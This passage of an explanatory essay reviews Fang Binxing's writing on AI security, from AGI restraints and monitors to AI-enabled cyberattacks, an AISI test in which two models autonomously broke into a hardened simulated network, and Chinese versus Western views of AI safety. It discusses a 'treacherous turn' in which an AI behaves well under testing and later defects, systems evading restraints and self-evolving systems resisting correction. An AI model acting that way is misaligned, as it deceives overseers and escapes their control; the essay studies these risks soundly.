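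Testing poses a similar problem. Liu and colleagues compare people and AGI to an employer and an employee whose interests may differ. An AGI could adapt its behaviour to what it knows of its supervisors, so good behaviour in early tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that obeyed while weak stops obeying. Pushing a dummy through a light curtain would not reveal this, since the arm doesn't know it is being tested.

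In the abstract of the last chapter of Fang's book, Gu and Fang ask whether advances in information technology will provide a perfect solution to AI security problems. Outside restraints seem unable to provide one, because they become less reliable as AI systems get better at predicting their supervisors.

### Restraining motives as well as actions

Liu and colleagues do propose something like a hoop, with explicit rules that limit what an AGI may do and a monitor that follows its behaviour over time and interrupts it from outside when it goes wrong. They would apply the rules to the part of the system that chooses actions, because the part that holds its values is too complex to restrain directly. But the monitor's task is harder than a light curtain's, because it has to judge whether the system's conduct reflects acceptable values, and the paper gives no test for that.

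Besides a hoop, Fang and his co-authors also try to give the system good motives in the first place. They take four approaches from Bostrom. Designers could state the system's rules or goals directly, limit the scope of its goals, start from a system with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent, or give it a procedure for working out the right standards. They acknowledge that a machine told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles, and that a system that starts out with decent motives may not keep them as it becomes more intelligent.

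Their suggestions for instilling human values are less convincing. They call evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random, score them and keep the best, "feasible". They also mention reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They then say that reproducing how humans acquired values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating a whole brain. Logogram says this reads "more like a ramble of some related thoughts" than a research plan, which is harsh but mostly fair. Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both need a score or reward that already reflects human values, and the authors don't explain where it would come from. They also recommend building AGI that learns how to learn, yet conclude that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative.

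Still, they are right that motives matter. If a system wants to get past its restraints, its builders have to anticipate every route, because the system needs to find only one. If it has no such wish, an imperfect hoop may be good enough, because it only has to catch mistakes. A hoop also gives people a chance to correct a system whose motives turn out worse than they thought. The two methods therefore work better together than either does alone, at least until a system is capable enough to defeat the hoop at will.

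In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. By mid-2025 he was arguing that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. Logogram notes that his academy has not produced much research on AI safety.

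## AI in cyberattacks and large language models, 2021 to 2026

Huang's image of spears and shields also fits Fang's work on cyberattacks, except that Fang recommends developing both attack and defense. His main text on the subject is the seven-page paper he wrote with Shi Jinqiao, Wang Zhongru and Yu Weiqiang in 2021, which belongs to AI for security, the first branch of his classification. Fang is the first author, so the paper is probably better evidence of his own views than most chapters of the book.

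Fang and colleagues wrote it for a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI that is secure and "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控). In Chinese policy, that phrase usually means technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, and it has little to do with human control of machines.

### The attacks the paper describes

The paper examines how AI worsens old threats and creates new ones in four areas of national security: political, economic, social and defence. The areas are defined by the kind of damage done, so one attack can fall under several. If a program shuts down a regional power grid, factories lose a day's output, hospitals run on generators and a nearby air base may lose power. The references include an account of the 2018 Facebook scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of users. This is probably an example of a threat to political security.

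The paper then describes three new kinds of attack, one of which is large-scale denial of service. An attacker floods a website with requests until real users can't get through. The requests typically come from thousands of hijacked devices that wait for commands. With AI, the devices could coordinate themselves, and defenders would have no central controller to cut off.

Another threat is disguised social engineering, which tricks people instead of machines. Swindlers used to have to choose between sending many clumsy emails and writing one convincing letter, but AI lets them easily write many convincing ones. The paper also describes the threat of targeted malicious code. Security companies soon notice ordinary malware because it attacks whatever it reaches. Targeted code can stay inactive until it detects its intended victim, so an analyst with a copy may see nothing wrong.

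Researchers had already demonstrated the last two, so this part of the paper is more a survey than a forecast. The paper cites a 2016 program that wrote Twitter messages tailored to each recipient, and DeepLocker, IBM's 2018 demonstration of malware that hides until it finds its target.

The forecast consists of three further kinds of attack:

- Covert attacks that sense their surroundings. A burglar who puts on the uniform of whoever works on each floor is harder to spot than one in a mask. Similarly, a program could learn what normal activity on a network looks like and imitate it. This would weaken the kind of intrusion detection on which Fang built his career, because there would be little unusual to detect.
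- Attacks by cooperating programs. Each program does part of the job and passes on what it finds, so removing one doesn't end the attack.
- Self-evolving attacks, which change in response to failure.

"Self-evolving" could mean that a program revises its plan and tools after a failed attempt or, much more alarmingly, that it keeps improving the model that does the planning.

### What Fang and his co-authors recommended

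The paper's first recommendation is to strengthen China's system for AI-assisted attack and defence until it has "equivalent capabilities" (对等能力). Since the text is about national security, this probably means capabilities equal to those of rival states. Being able to attack is useful for defence because attacking your own network shows you where its holes are, as with Fang's VPN tests on the firewall. But the ability to strike back does little to protect a hospital from a criminal gang that has no network worth attacking. And if every state wants to match the others, each advance gives the rest a reason to build more.

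The second recommendation is to share data on AI security and make data the basis of new attack and defence techniques. A bank that has been attacked holds records that could help other banks, but it has strong reasons to keep them private. A shared pool would help make such records available, but it would also be an attractive place for attackers to plant poisoned examples.

The third is to test the techniques against opponents, so that they work in practice as well as in a paper.

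Jia Yan, Fang and colleagues (2021) cover the use of AI for defense in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense*, published in the same journal issue. They propose a "knowledge brain" for network security, which would combine large amounts of fast-changing data from many sources and use it to judge attacks. For example, if a company gets 10,000 alarms a day, a system with a record of each machine's weaknesses could discard the alarms about attacks that can't succeed and leave staff with the few that matter. They also recommend assessing the security of the AI itself, which is sensible because an attacker who fooled it would mislead everyone relying on it.

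### A test in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results that bear on some of these forecasts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. In April a model had become the first to complete an easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

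The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the American company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

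*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

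Several test conditions helped the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the institute had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. The institute had switched off one Windows defence because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network setup also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

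Other conditions probably made the task harder than a real break-in. The network had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten accounts and ageing machines found in most companies. It was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can break into a well-built network that nobody is watching. How they would perform against an alert security team is still unknown.

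| Attack in the 2021 paper | What the test adds |
|---|---|
| Large-scale denial of service | Nothing: the task was to get in, not to overwhelm a service |
| Disguised social engineering | Nothing: the network had no real users |
| Targeted malicious code | Some support: the models built tools for the systems they met, but the test didn't measure hiding until a chosen victim appears |
| Covert attacks | Little: protection software was running, but nobody was looking for intruders |
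| Cooperating programs | Nothing: the test wasn't about cooperation between attackers |
| Self-evolving attacks | Support for the weaker sense: the models revised their methods during a run, but didn't change themselves |

The evidence for self-evolution is that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier test networks. Fang and his co-authors were right to worry that a detector looking for known attack tools would have trouble with an attacker who makes new ones during the attack.

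The list of six kinds of attack doesn't include a general-purpose model that can plan and carry out a whole intrusion. All six seem to be specialised products that somebody would have to develop, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra is a general language model that also writes essays and business software. This is a problem for the recommendation to build on shared security data, because a model can evidently be very good at attack without being a dedicated security product, although OpenAI may have trained it on plenty of security material. The recommendation to test against opponents has held up better, and Zero Energy is a good example of such a test, though it has no live defender.

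### Fang on large language models

Little is on record from Fang alone about ChatGPT, large models or agents. The best sources are three recent papers in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, each of which lists him last among three or five authors. They show what his circle is working on, and he presumably agrees with them, but no single sentence can safely be attributed to him.

Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, divide the risks of language models into two classes. Intrinsic security (*neisheng*, a term also used in the 2020 book) covers risks from the model's internal complexity, and application security covers risks from its interaction with the outside world. "Derivative" security, the book's name for harm to people outside the system, isn't one of the classes. The division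 is closer to the inherent and application risks in the first version of the national framework than to Fang's own scheme.

The change makes sense for chatbots. Fraud with a cloned voice was hard to place in the 2020 classification, but it is plainly a misuse of an application. The paper also records real incidents on standard "risk label cards", which AI and human experts fill in together. It then grades the risks as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring method from Microsoft.

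In its usual form, DREAD rates a threat from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, the share of users affected and discoverability, and averages the scores. A flaw that makes a shop's chatbot reveal other customers' addresses in response to a certain question might score 6, 9, 8, 7 and 8, which averages 7.6, a high risk. A disaster that would do the greatest possible damage to everyone (10 and 10) but is very hard to discover, exploit or repeat (1, 1 and 1) averages 4.6, so the leaked addresses rank as more urgent. A simple average is therefore a poor way to rank catastrophes, and a modified version would have to give extra weight to damage to avoid this.

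*Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the 2020 scheme. It describes four abilities that keep an AI system working when something goes wrong: robustness against noise and change, defence against attack, recovery after damage, and evolution, which means improving in response to new conditions.

Their account of robustness is useful because it includes failures that occur without an attacker. They describe everything a model can do as a space, with a smaller region where the model is reliable. Outside that region the model still runs, but nobody can guarantee its accuracy. A chatbot might describe aspirin correctly and then invent a dose for a rare drug in the same confident tone. They call this a spontaneous risk and note that defences against attackers do little to reduce it.

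The authors find that research has concentrated on robustness in training and defence after release, and has neglected recovery. They consider this neglect more serious as large models become part of a country's infrastructure, because one failure could spread to every service built on the same model. Some robustness methods also require more than ten times the resources of ordinary training.

The call for evolution is harder to reconcile with Fang's earlier work. In 2021 self-evolution was a future form of attack, and Liu and colleagues thought self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. The 2026 paper recommends research on systems that adjust their own structure and even their training objectives as conditions change, provided that they remain safe, explainable and ethical. The recommendation depends mostly on that condition. If a hospital approves a diagnostic system in March and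 the system has changed its own objective by June, the March tests are weak evidence of how it now behaves. Engineers could restore the March version, a recovery method the paper includes, but only if someone noticed that the June version was worse. The paper says that research on self-evolution under safety and ethical constraints is inadequate, but it doesn't discuss a system that resists correction.

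A third paper, *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* by Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang, borrows a method from ecology. An ecologist studying a pollutant asks how toxic it is, how much of it reaches the fish and how it affects them. Similarly, the paper assesses how faithful a model's output is, how widely people have adopted and come to trust the model, and how well the authorities can manage it. The three branches of 2020 did not include reliance or government capacity. They are worthwhile additions, since a slightly better chatbot that every doctor trusts is more dangerous than an unreliable one that ten doctors consult.

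### What Chinese institutions mean by AI safety

Foreign observers disagree about how much Chinese work on *anquan* has in common with AI safety as Western researchers understand it. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that the resemblance is partly an illusion. His main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released that March. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Sample questions co-written by one of the drafting bodies treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

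Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government initiatives. The test covered only a few questions and three models, but it showed the standards' priorities reflected in products that people use. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through a foreign provider, so the restriction was probably in the model itself. Unlike the Great Firewall, which blocks forbidden pages at the border, a restriction trained into a model applies wherever the model is installed.

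The main evidence on the other side is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. It draws on dozens of interviews to examine the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The researchers judge that the experts involved seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps to make a dangerous pathogen or escapes human control.

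They are more cautious about the government. The association mostly represents China abroad and showed few signs of taking on the testing of advanced models at home. The government may support the association more to gain a seat at international meetings than out of fear of AI, and it puts economic growth first.

More recent evidence strengthens the case that at least some prominent scientists are serious. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the institute's founder, joined foreign colleagues in London in April 2026 to sign a statement on AI-driven attacks. The signatories warned that groups with limited skills and no state backing might acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. They called for countries to work together on prevention, whereas Fang and his co-authors wanted equivalent capabilities in 2021.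 Matching a rival state's arsenal doesn't help much if the danger comes from small groups.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Singer and colleagues note that some of the association's members test models both for output that damages China's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. An institution can care about both, and Colville doesn't deny that scientists should talk about catastrophic risks. They disagree mainly about what a Chinese promise of "AI safety" commits a company to. Colville has the better evidence on this, because companies must meet the content rules to launch a product, and the association has no comparable power.

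### Where Fang's texts fall

Fang's texts contain both concerns. The book's hoop is meant for AI that might get out of human control, a worry close to that of Yao and his foreign colleagues. The 2021 paper puts political security first among its four areas. In Chinese official usage, that term refers above all to the security of Communist Party rule, though the Facebook case in the references would also worry a democratic government. The 2026 paper on resilience is mostly about reliability, an engineering problem that isn't specific to China.

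Colville criticizes the regulator's standards and the companies that apply them, and doesn't mention Fang. Fang's part in internet filtering doesn't show that his AI work is also censorship. The objection to the firewall is mainly about what people may read, while the objections to the AI work are mostly about whether the categories are clear and the safeguards would work. Someone who thinks the firewall is indefensible can still accept that a factory robot needs an independent stop, and a supporter of the firewall might find the 2020 classification muddled.

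The two criticisms do overlap when the supposed danger is an AI system's output. A heading like "application security" can cover both a chatbot that helps a swindler and one that answers a question about Taiwan. Engineers can use the same filter for both, but deciding which answers count as harmful isn't an engineering question.
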